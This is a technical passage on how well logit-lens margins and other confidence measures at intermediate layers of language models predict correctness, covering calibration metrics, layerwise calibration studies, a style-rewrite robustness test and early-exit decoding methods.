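Inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong need separate curves, because pooling them can hide differences between the two groups. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word and tracks that word's probability through a model's 28 layers. The curves for successes and failures overlap near zero up to layer 21. After that, the probability peaks around layer 25 and falls when the model follows the instruction, but keeps rising when it doesn't. A plot of margins might show this split earlier, because margins make differences between very small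 probabilities visible.

Researchers should group inputs by whether the model's final answer is right and keep each input in the same group at every layer. Regrouping them at each layer by whether that layer's readout is right would separate the two groups' truth margins perfectly by construction. They should also report the size of each group. With 100 questions and a final accuracy of 86%, the group with wrong answers has only 14 inputs, and its 10th percentile depends on one or two of them.

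## Whether larger margins mean more accurate readouts

Large margins are a useful sign of confidence only if readouts with large margins are correct, or match the model's final output, more often than other readouts. One test is whether the probabilities computed from the logits match how often the readouts are correct. The other is only whether correct readouts score higher than incorrect ones, and a layer can pass either test while failing the other.

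### Calibration, ranking and selection

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

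The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest difference between accuracy and confidence in any bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Bins on the diagonal are calibrated, bins below it are overconfident and bins above it are underconfident.

A raw margin is not a probability, so it has no calibration error until some function, such as the softmax, converts it into one.

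AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. The curve plots the share of correct readouts that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect readouts that do, as the threshold is lowered. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct readout outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score that ranks backwards falls below 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses AUROC alongside expected calibration error (ECE) because calibration does not show whether the scores rank predictions correctly.

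A third tool is the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs kept. The researcher keeps only the 10% of inputs with the highest confidence, then the top 20%, and so on, and records the accuracy each time. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve.

Four readouts with two candidates each are enough to show how the measures differ.

| Margin | Stated confidence | Correct? | Accuracy if kept with all those above |
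|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 99% | Yes | 100% |
| 3.9 | 98% | Yes | 100% |
| 3.5 | 97% | No | 67% |
| 3.2 | 96% | No | 50% |

Both correct readouts score higher than both incorrect ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.5% and the accuracy is 50%, which gives an ECE of 0.475. A measure that assigned 50% to every readout would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. An engineer who wants to accept the best half of the readouts needs the first measure, even though its probabilities are badly calibrated.

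Using a separate temperature for each layer can reduce that layer's ECE, but it does not change the order of the margins, so AUROC and the accuracy curve stay the same.

AUROC also depends on which readouts are compared. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues had models answer each question several times. Correct responses had a larger logit gap than incorrect responses to other questions 80.1% of the time, but a larger gap than incorrect responses to the same question only 58.3% of the time. About 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC of 0.799 almost entirely reflects comparisons between questions.

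Pooling layers would create a similar problem. Suppose every margin is 1 at a layer with 25% accuracy and 5 at a layer with 75% accuracy. Within each layer, the margin can't distinguish right readouts from wrong ones. The pooled AUROC is still 0.75, because the more accurate layer has larger margins.

### From a margin to the chance of being right

With two candidates, a simple model gives the exact relation between margin and accuracy. Suppose that the truth margin $t$ at some layer varies across inputs as a normal distribution with mean $u$ and standard deviation $s$. A user without the answer key sees only its size, $m = |t|$. The readout is right if $t = m$ and wrong if $t = -m$, so the odds of its being right are the ratio of the normal curve's heights at those two points:

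$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid m)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid m)} = \frac{e^{-(m-u)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(m+u)^2/2s^2}} = e^{2um/s^2}.$$

Converting the odds to a probability gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2um/s^2}}, \qquad\text{while the softmax states}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The softmax probability matches the readout's accuracy only if $2u = s^2$. With $u = 1$ and $s = 2$, a readout with a margin of 2 is right 73% of the time, but the softmax gives 88%. Doubling every logit widens this gap without changing any answers.

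| | $u=1$, $s=2$ | All margins doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 88% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The readout that had a margin of 2 now has a margin of 4. It is still right 73% of the time, but its confidence is 98%. Dividing the margins by a temperature of $s^2/2u$, which is 2 in the first column and 4 in the second, makes the probabilities exact.

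In this model, readouts with larger margins are more accurate when $u$ is positive. If $u$ is zero, accuracy does not depend on the margin. If $u$ is negative, the layer is wrong more often than right, and its most confident readouts are the least accurate.

The model assumes that the lens doesn't favour either candidate. Suppose instead that the logit lens adds 2 to the margin of "dog" over "cat" on every picture, that half the pictures show dogs, and that $u$ and $s$ would be 1 and 2 without this bias. A margin of 2 for "dog" is then right 50% of the time and a margin of 2 for "cat" 88% of the time, so no function of the margin's size alone can give the correct accuracy for both.

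The formula also assumes that all inputs are equally hard. Suppose half the inputs have $u = 3$, the other half are guesses with $u = 0$, and $s$ is 2 for both. Readouts with a margin of 2 are then right 70% of the time, and those with a margin of 6 are right 97% of the time. Accuracy still rises with the margin, but the formula, fitted to the 70% at a margin of 2, would give only 92% at a margin of 6. With more than two candidates, the probability also depends on the rest of the distribution, and the formula no longer applies.

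The same derivation works for agreement if $t$ is the margin of the model's final choice rather than that of the correct answer, but the resulting probability is generally different.

### Tests on final outputs

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested a model of this kind on final answers in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They showed language models that accept images two patches of visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast, and gave similar tasks with circles and rounded shapes. They set the difficulty exactly and then varied irrelevant details, such as the precise noise pattern, to see how the margin changed between equally hard images.

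The model predicts that readouts with larger margins are more often right, even among equally hard images. It also predicts that errors on easy images have small margins, because the evidence has to be distorted a long way just to cross zero. The first prediction held for every combination of model and task in the main analysis, and the second for all but one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the contrast task, the margin had an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.864 for image difficulty. A single temperature for each task gave well-calibrated probabilities on 2,000 held-out images.

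Margins were less informative when the models had to compare the populations of two cities from memory. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time, and among pairs with similar population ratios, answers with larger margins were still right more often. On questions about blurred pictures of simple objects, the margin again predicted correctness, but the margins of wrong answers didn't shrink as the pictures became clearer. The normal model may not describe such tasks, although Kumaran and colleagues point out that blur removes evidence instead of favouring one answer, so the normal model's predictions for blurred pictures are unclear.

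Qwen could also withhold any contrast answer that it rated less than 60% likely to be right. It gave only 12.3% of its answers, and these were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all answers, including those withheld. Keeping the same number of answers with the largest margins would have raised accuracy by another 0.05 percentage points, to 100%. However, 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right.

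Larger margins are a less reliable sign of accuracy on harder questions. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports an AUROC for the top-two margin of 0.734 on English questions and 0.646 on Arabic ones for a Qwen model, and 0.600 and 0.579 for Jais, another model. Even when Jais answered only the 20% of English questions on which its margins were largest, it got 44.8% of them wrong.

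### Calibration from layer to layer

These results concern final outputs, but Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration at every layer of four open models: Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They divided about 14,000 questions into science and engineering, humanities, social sciences and other subjects, and shuffled the answer options. At each layer they applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt and computed accuracy, ECE and MCE.

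In Phi-2, accuracy stays near 25% until layer 22 (counting from 0), then rises and levels off by about layer 26. But calibration error climbs to a peak near layer 28 and then falls towards the last layer. Reliability diagrams for layers 20 to 31 show the gap between confidence and accuracy widening and then narrowing. Joshi and colleagues call the fall in calibration error a "confidence correction phase". They found one in all four models they tested, each of which has 32 layers.

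| Model | Accuracy rises from | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

Calibration error falls at nearly the same depth in every model, but it does not always start to rise when accuracy levels off. In Llama-3-8B, the two points are eight layers apart. In Llama-2-7B, calibration error starts to rise while accuracy is still improving. So overconfidence doesn't simply begin once a model has settled on its answers.

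When accuracy is stable, a change in ECE must come mainly from the stated probabilities. A readout at layer 28 of Phi-2 is about as likely to be right as the final output, but its stated probabilities are too high. Similar accuracy doesn't establish that the readout and the final output give the same answers, because accuracy would also stay at 60% if a tenth of the answers changed from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right.

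Joshi and colleagues interpret the fall as the model actively regulating its confidence. But part of the peak could come from the logit lens, because the unembedding is trained to read only the last layer's vectors. Margins at layer 28 could therefore have the wrong scale even if the later layers turn the same vectors into calibrated outputs. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens, or with a separate temperature for each layer, would show how much of the peak remains. Computing AUROC at each layer would show whether confidence also ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably in the last layers, which ECE doesn't measure.

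The correction is clear only on MMLU. On four tests with two answer options each, covering grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy keeps rising through the later layers. So a change in calibration error on these tests could come from better answers as well as changes in confidence.

#### The null-space test

Entropy neurons are one possible cause of the correction. They adjust confidence by writing in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. To test the role of these directions, Joshi and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's directions with the smallest effect on the logits and decoded every layer of Phi-2 again. Accuracy stayed about the same. ECE rose and fell slightly, and MCE somewhat more. They conclude that these directions are only a secondary factor in the correction.

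The test can't rule out entropy neurons, because they act mainly through the final normalisation. Removing directions from the unembedding doesn't change the vector's length, which the normalisation has already divided by. The test would therefore find little change even if entropy neurons made the whole correction. A better test would remove those directions from the vector before normalisation, or hold the normalisation scale fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

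#### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls confidence. They took the change that each of Phi-2's last three layers makes to the residual vector, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged them:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell=29}^{31} \frac{h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

An appendix instead describes the method as using linear probes aligned with calibration error. Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The calibration direction wasn't confined to directions that have little or no effect on the unembedding's output.

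The same method did not work consistently on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, even when Joshi and colleagues computed a new direction for each model. All three models have a correction phase, so the direction can't be a general explanation of that phase.

Even in Phi-2, normalisation could explain the intervention's effect. Adding almost any vector that the unembedding maps close to zero would shrink the margins through normalisation, and smaller margins alone would improve the calibration of an overconfident layer. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether $\hat c$ has a more specific effect.

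### Why another study prefers earlier layers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. The last layer was usually the best calibrated for English, but a layer shortly before it was better for most other languages. On a version of MMLU in 15 languages, using one intermediate layer instead of the last reduced ECE from 0.224 to 0.143 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.244 to 0.176 for Aya, a multilingual model.

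They suggest that the last layers specialise in English output, while the layers before them represent meaning in a form shared across languages. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the two studies measured different things.

Joshi and colleagues check whether each layer's own answer is correct. *Beyond the Final Layer* instead uses the probability that an earlier layer assigns to the model's final answer to predict whether that final answer is correct. If the earlier layer gives a different answer a higher probability, this counts as low confidence in the final answer, not as an error.

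With this measure, an overconfident model can have a well-calibrated middle layer almost automatically. The final answer typically has a probability near zero in early layers. If this probability rises with depth and ends up higher than the accuracy, it must match the accuracy somewhere in between. ECE will tend to be low there, even if the probabilities at that layer don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

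Results on maths problems in eight languages fit this explanation. The confidence score in these tests is the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, averaged over the solution Llama-3.1-8B generates.

| Language | Final accuracy | ECE at the last layer | Best-calibrated layer | ECE at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 18% | 0.660 | 23 | 0.016 |
| French | 41% | 0.425 | 27 | 0.051 |
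| Thai | 41% | 0.427 | 27 | 0.090 |
| Japanese | 45% | 0.369 | 28 | 0.062 |
| Russian | 53% | 0.303 | 30 | 0.082 |
| German | 55% | 0.262 | 29 | 0.099 |
| Spanish | 55% | 0.267 | 29 | 0.060 |
| English | 64% | 0.180 | 29 | 0.119 |

In every row, accuracy and final ECE add up to between 81% and 84%. This would happen if the average gap at the last layer were about the same in every language and too high in all of them. The differences in final ECE would then come almost entirely from accuracy. The best layer also tends to be earlier where accuracy is lower, as expected if the gap rises through the layers and passes 18% before 55%. Bengali's very low ECE at layer 23 is therefore weak evidence that the layer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

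AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it can show whether an intermediate layer does more than match average confidence to average accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, the chosen layer improved Aya's calibration but lowered its AUROC from 0.683 to 0.667. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.714, which a closer match between the averages can't explain.

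Llama also differs from Aya in being underconfident outside English, where its final answers average 34.5% confidence and 41.2% accuracy. A late fall in confidence, like the one in Joshi and colleagues' models, would worsen calibration here but improve it where a model is overconfident. The same change could therefore have occurred in both studies, with opposite effects on calibration.

Some of the underconfidence may come from probability that goes to tokens other than the answer letters. *Beyond the Final Layer* defines confidence as the highest of the option probabilities, which sum to one. With four options it couldn't be below 25%, but the reported average for Llama is 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese, so the figures seem to use the full vocabulary. An answer "B" with a probability of 30% would then count as underconfident even if the other three letters had only 1% each and B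 had 91% of the probability among the letters. This can't be the full explanation, because English remained better calibrated when the researchers compared the likelihoods of the four complete answers instead.

In English, *Beyond the Final Layer* finds that Llama's calibration improves steadily with depth, but Joshi and colleagues find that calibration error peaks near layer 28 of a closely related model. The first study put eight worked examples in each prompt, while the second used none. The first study's formula for the readout also omits the final normalisation. If its experiments omitted it too, the margins would depend on the length of the residual vector. Computing both measures on the same readouts would show which of these differences matters.

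### Rewriting the style of an article

Calibration on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the style of news articles while trying to keep their factual claims the same. They ran Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, without any training for the task, on three collections of real and fake articles.

On the original articles, all nine model-collection pairs showed the pattern that Joshi and colleagues describe, in which calibration error rises after the answer emerges, at around layer 22 of 32, and falls again in the last layers. The two studies' curves are not comparable in the early layers, though. Singh and colleagues scored over the whole vocabulary, as they understood the earlier method to do. But Phi-2's 25% in the early layers suggests that Joshi and colleagues compared only the four answer letters.

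The attacks rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer* or the *Sun*. The table gives final-layer results for the LUN collection, averaged over four versions of the attack.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, original | ECE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87% | 49% | 0.016 | 0.335 |
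| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 53% | 0.070 | 0.403 |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 51% | 0.048 | 0.302 |

From the layers where the answer forms onward, accuracy on the rewritten articles stays at about chance or below, while confidence remains near 95%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks the late correction. Llama's final figures suggest that the correction still happens but is far too small. ECE can't be less than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama's average final confidence was at most 82% on the rewritten articles. On the originals it was between 85% and 89%. So the last layers lowered confidence on both, but accuracy was 38 percentage points lower on the rewritten articles.

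The most damaging version of the attack pushed accuracy significantly below 50% in all nine pairings, to 37% for Llama on LUN. No temperature can correct this overconfidence, because even an extremely high one leaves the confidence of a two-way choice at 50%, which is 13 points above Llama's accuracy on LUN. Under the normal model, $u$ would be negative, and the readouts with the largest margins would be the most likely to be wrong.

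To find out which styles were responsible, Singh and colleagues compared articles with neutral, objective, sensational and emotional rewrites of the same text. Final ECE rose by 0.22 to 0.40 when averaged over the sensational and emotional rewrites, and changed by −0.03 to +0.10 when averaged over the neutral and objective ones. The layer-by-layer curves for the neutral and objective rewrites follow those for the originals, while the curves for the sensational and emotional rewrites separate from them in the upper layers.

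The models may be classifying articles by their tone, or the charged rewrites may be unusual enough to make them worse at any task. Testing the models on identifying the topic of the same rewrites would help to decide between these explanations. All the rewrites also came from one model, GPT-3.5, and another writer's sensational style might reduce performance less.

The attack affects correctness, but it does not necessarily affect whether an intermediate readout agrees with the final output. If the readout at layer 24 gives the wrong verdict and later layers keep it, a large margin at that layer still correctly predicts the output. An early-exit system would save computation and give the same wrong answers as the full model.

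### Truth margins in vision-language models

Mann and colleagues compared predictors for yes/no questions about pictures, and their results appear to be direct evidence that margins predict correctness. The table gives the AUROC of the truth margin and three other scores.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth margin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
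| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Probe on one layer's vector | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The truth margin uses the answer key, and its sign at the last layer shows whether the model's answer is correct, so its AUROC there would be 1. The published values are lower, which suggests that they come from earlier layers, although the comparison doesn't specify the layer.

An earlier layer reduces the circularity without removing it. Suppose that a layer's yes/no readout matches the final answer 72% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong, and that every margin has the same size. When the final answer is right, the truth margin is positive in 72% of cases. When the final answer is wrong, a disagreeing readout must be right, so the truth margin is positive in 28% of cases. The AUROC, counting ties as half, is

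$$0.72^2 + \tfrac12\,(2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28) = 0.72.$$

In an example where the size of the margin contains no information, the truth-margin AUROC is still 0.72, the same as LLaVA's. A score of 0.72 can therefore reflect only that an early readout agrees with the output 72% of the time.

A fair test would use only the size of the margin between "yes" and "no", ignoring its sign. The closest scores in the table are the probability of the answer and entropy. If "yes" and "no" had all the probability, both scores would rank the final answers exactly as the top-two margin does. Their results differ by 0.02 to 0.04, so some probability must go to other tokens, but the top-two margin at the last layer would probably also score only slightly above 0.5.

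Mann and colleagues trained the probe, a small classifier, to predict correctness from the residual vector at one layer. It uses the answer key only during training, not to make predictions on new questions. For LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, the vector therefore contains a good deal of information about correctness that the output probabilities don't reflect.

A single intermediate margin can be misleading, as one of PaliGemma's errors shows. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, the model wrongly answered "No". At layer 14 of 18, "No" led by 9.57, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.99% in a choice between two candidates. In the final output, the probability of "No" was 54.6%.

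## Other confidence measures and the early-exit test

Early exit means stopping a model before its last layer when the next token is easy to predict. Stopping at layer 20 of 32, for example, would save more than a third of the work on that token. The system decodes the vector at successive layers and outputs the top token as soon as some confidence measure passes a threshold. If the measure never passes the threshold, the model runs all its layers.

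Engineers usually add early exit to get the full model's text sooner, so the natural test is whether the early prediction agrees with the full model's. This test needs no answer key, because the full model supplies the labels on any text. A wrong exit can also harm later predictions, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that when a 24-layer model produced every token from layer 12, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178 and the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens.

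Early exit is also a harsher test of a confidence measure than ranking the readouts of one layer, because the rule stops at the first layer whose readout passes. Suppose a measure wrongly approves an unready readout 5% of the time, independently at each layer. After ten such layers, the rule will have stopped too soon on about 40% of tokens.

### Three measures in one framework

In 2022, Schuster and colleagues set out the framework that many later methods build on. They used T5, a Google model in which one stack of layers processes the input and a second stack generates the output. The second stack had eight layers in the version they used. Before testing early exits, they trained this stack to predict the next token from every layer, giving more weight to later layers. Its intermediate readouts were therefore much better than those the logit lens would give on an ordinary model.

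In an eight-layer model, a token that exits at layer 3 has no vectors at layers 4 to 8, but attention at those layers uses them when the model processes later tokens. Schuster and colleagues therefore copied the layer-3 vector into the missing layers. To measure how much copying alone affects quality, they used an oracle, a rule that is given the full model's output and exits at the first layer whose prediction matches it. On news summaries, the oracle used 1.53 layers per token on average and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The full model scored 38.32. Copying lowered the score by only 0.08, and a perfect confidence measure could have skipped about four fifths of the layers.

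They then compared three measures that don't need the final output. Softmax response is the gap between the top two probabilities. State similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors at successive layers, on the theory that a vector that has stopped changing needs no further processing. The third measure is a small linear classifier that estimates from the vector whether the layer's top token matches the final one. They trained it last, with the rest of the model frozen.

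Each measure still needs a threshold. The engineer first chooses a tolerance $\delta$ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. For each one, it runs $n$ calibration prompts, records the average difference $\hat E$, and computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the true average exceeds the tolerance:

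$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E)^2}.$$

A threshold passes if $p$ is at most 0.05. The search ends at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration prompts, the average difference at that threshold is within the tolerance on new prompts of the same kind. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives $p = 0.007$ and passes, while a difference of 0.07 gives $p = 0.17$ and fails. Schuster and colleagues used a tighter bound in practice.

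This guarantee holds however bad the confidence measure is. A bad measure forces a strict threshold, so the model rarely exits early. The number of layers used at a fixed tolerance is therefore a fair way to compare measures. The table gives the average number of layers used, out of eight, and the overall speedup at a tolerance of 0.1.

| Measure | News summaries | English to French | Question answering |
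|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| State similarity | 8.00 (1.00×) | 7.68 (1.00×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Exit classifier | 7.16 (1.42×) | 5.50 (2.05×) | 2.59 (1.10×) |

Softmax response used the fewest layers on all three tasks at every tolerance in the comparison. With state similarity, the model almost never exited early on the two tasks with longer outputs. This isn't surprising, because how far the hidden state moves is a poor guide to which token has the highest logit. A small move can swap two tokens with nearly equal logits, while a large move leaves the ranking unchanged if it is in a direction the unembedding maps to zero.

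Of the three measures, softmax response is the closest to the top-two logit margin, but the two can give very different results in early layers. A threshold on the probability gap would easily reject a readout like "Alles" at layer 10 of the Eiffel Tower example. A threshold on the logit margin would have to be above 1.1 to reject it, and would then also reject many good readouts if their margins were small. The success of softmax response is evidence for a measure that includes the probability of all the other tokens.

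### The cost of checking

At the settings in the table, softmax response saved layers on every task but reduced the number of operations only on question answering, to about a third. The model used about 1.5 times as many operations on translation as it would have without early exit, and about 2.3 times as many on the summaries. Each check multiplies the vector by the whole unembedding, which in a small model can take more operations than the layer it might save. Those two tasks ran faster only because the next layer can start while the check is running, which is little help on a phone or another device with no spare capacity.

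*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) removes most of this computation. The model computes the full softmax only at the first two layers. It then keeps the unembedding rows for the highest-ranked tokens, such as the top 64, and later checks compare only those. This works because, in a model trained for early exit, the token the model finally predicts usually ranks near the top very early. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, it was in the top ten at layer 2 in 95% of cases. With a strict threshold on T5-large, which has 24 layers, pruning cut the operations per token to about a seventh with no loss of accuracy, but the time spent on checks fell by only 17%.

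Pruning the vocabulary leaves the logit margin unchanged as long as the top two tokens are kept. It raises the top probability and the probability gap, because the softmax divides by a smaller total, so a threshold chosen on the full vocabulary becomes easier to pass. On SQuAD, the average exit moved only from layer 20.9 to 20.8, which suggests that the discarded tokens had little probability by then.

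### Saturation layers are known only in hindsight

The saturation layer is the layer after which the top token no longer changes. An early-exit test cannot confirm that the model has reached it, because that depends on the readouts at every later layer. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" becomes the top token at layer 25, loses first place at layer 32, and regains it for good at layer 33 of 34, which is therefore the saturation layer. Schuster and colleagues' oracle would exit at layer 25, the first layer whose top token matches the final output. Both rules require the final output. A margin can be computed at the current layer, but it can only estimate whether the top token will keep its lead.

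In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to lower ranks, so that the second saturation layer is the one after which the second-ranked prediction no longer changes. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT2-XL as it read 60,000 tokens of news text, and found that the top five predictions tend to settle in order of rank, starting with the first. The same tendency appeared in image and speech models and, for the top four ranks, in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights.

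The places only tend to settle in order. The score for this order ranges from −1 to 1 and counts two places that settle at the same layer as a violation. It averaged 0.19 for the trained GPT2-XL and 0.08 for the untrained one, and was above zero for 67% and 49% of tokens respectively.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the network finishes one rank before it starts on the next. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. When B overtakes A for first place, A usually drops to second, so second place changes at the same layer. The token in second place stays there only if B jumps above it and A falls below it in a single step. Logits at lower ranks are also closer together, so smaller changes can reorder them. With random logits, the average gap just below rank $k$ is $1/k$ of the top-two margin. Neither effect depends on training, which would explain why random weights show the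 pattern too.

The paper's most useful evidence comes from a classifier that reads the vector at one layer and predicts how many of the top ranks have settled. It chose correctly among five possible answers 91.4% of the time. The training data was balanced across layers so that the classifier couldn't simply learn to label vectors from deep layers as settled. The vector therefore does contain information about whether the top prediction will change again.

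They also took a vector from a position where the top token had settled and copied it into another position with the same eventual top token. The top token at the second position then often settled at once. Vectors from before the saturation layer almost never had this effect. They interpret this as the copied vector turning on a switch. But a vector from after saturation already gives the shared token as its readout, and later layers are unlikely to change that in such a similar context. The result would be much the same if the vector contained only a secure lead for that token.

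### How an early exit could beat the full model

Lioubashevski and colleagues used the classifier as an exit rule, stopping at the first layer where it predicted that the top-ranked token would no longer change. They scored each method by how often it predicted the actual next word.

| Method | Best accuracy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 35.9% | 1.126× |
| State similarity | 37.5% | 1.003× |
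| Their classifier | 40.0% | 1.185× |

Comparing methods at similar speeds is fairer than comparing their best accuracies, which for the first two methods depend on the thresholds the researchers tried. A strict enough threshold on softmax response would prevent nearly all early exits and give the full model's accuracy. At similar speeds, the classifier is still more accurate. State similarity had 33.3% accuracy at a speedup of 1.197, and softmax response had 35.7% at 1.148.

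The table also gives a good idea of the full model's accuracy. At a speedup of 1.003, state similarity skips almost nothing, and its accuracy had levelled off at 37.4% to 37.5% as the threshold rose. The classifier therefore seems to beat the full model by about 2.5 percentage points while skipping a sixth of its layers. A perfect detector of settled tokens couldn't do this. It would always give the full model's answer and so have exactly the full model's accuracy. In general,

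$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{exit}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{full}} = P(\text{only exit right}) - P(\text{only full model right}).$$

A gain of 2.5 points means that the exits disagreed with the final output on at least 2.5% of tokens, and that they were right more often than the final output on the tokens where the two disagreed. This is possible because intermediate readouts are sometimes right when the final output is wrong. However, each of those improvements counts as an error when exits are scored by their agreement with the final output.

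According to a footnote, Lioubashevski and colleagues limited all their experiments to tokens whose top-ranked prediction settled within the first 85% of the layers, so that there would be enough later layers to study. For GPT2-XL, that means layer 40 or earlier (the token in their opening illustration settles at layer 44). This is reasonable for studying the order in which ranks settle, but it makes the early-exit result harder to interpret because it removes the tokens on which an early exit is riskiest. If the exclusion also covers the exit test, as the wording implies, a rule that always stopped at layer 41 would agree with the full model every time and run 1.17 times as fast, without any confidence measure. A real system couldn't exclude the late-settling tokens, because it would have to run every layer to find them.

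Schuster and colleagues give a small example of the same effect in a news summary. Of two early-exit versions, the one with the looser threshold differed more from the full model's text but was closer to the human reference. Their framework lets an engineer calibrate against references instead of the full model's output. This permits such exits, but the calibration counts any improvement over the full model as zero.

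### Pairing a cheap check with a better readout

An exit rule determines when to stop and what to output. In *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a different method for each. They consider only questions with a one-token answer, such as a letter or "yes".

The SimLens readout takes two vectors from an intermediate layer, one at the start-of-text marker and one at the answer token. It runs only these two through the model's remaining layers, instead of using a learned map, and decodes the result. This takes a small fraction of the usual computation because the remaining layers don't process the rest of the prompt. With LLaMA-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, SimLens reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18. The logit lens was less accurate than SimLens until layer 28.

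The average gain over direct decoding, 43 percentage points at the layers where SimLens did best, is less impressive than it looks. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, SimLens answered 84.9% of the questions correctly at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, and direct decoding answered none correctly. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so the direct readout must have ranked other words above both answers. Comparing only "yes" and "no" could have closed much of the gap without a new method. The tests also give a reason for caution about the tuned lens, because one that Ma and colleagues trained only on ARC scored at most 52.6% on BoolQ, against 83.9% for the logit lens.

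SimLens is too slow to run at every layer to decide whether to stop, so Ma and colleagues trained a linear map to approximate its output and used the entropy of the approximation as the confidence measure. The combined method, SimExit, checks the entropy every few layers. When the entropy falls below a threshold, the model stops processing the full prompt and runs only the two remaining vectors through the later layers. The average speedup was 1.15 at the settings with the best accuracy, and 1.40 with an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point.

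They chose entropy because the gap between the top two probabilities is too cautious when several tokens are plausible. This is a good objection if the plausible tokens are synonyms, but in a multiple-choice question the top two tokens are usually rival answers, so caution about a near tie is appropriate.

### Exit rules in 2026

Recent exit rules mostly combine or adjust the same few measures. *RKSC* (2026) stops when entropy is both low and nearly unchanged since the layer before. The second condition can hold even when the top prediction changes, because 90% for A and 10% for B gives the same entropy as the reverse. As written, the algorithm also skips the final normalisation, so its entropies depend on the length of the residual vector. *SpecBound* (2026) raises the temperature in shallow layers, where high confidence is often false. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*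 (2026) classifies a text sentence by sentence, using more layers for each new sentence. It adds up the probability gaps in favour of each class and stops when one total is large enough, so several moderately confident readouts can count for as much as one very confident one.

Xie, Li and Kang (2026), in *FlexEE*, made the most direct comparison of measures. They used Llama models given extra training for early exit and about 300,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each layer, they found the lowest threshold at which a chosen share of the accepted readouts agreed with the final layer. The best measure is the one that accepts the most tokens at its threshold.

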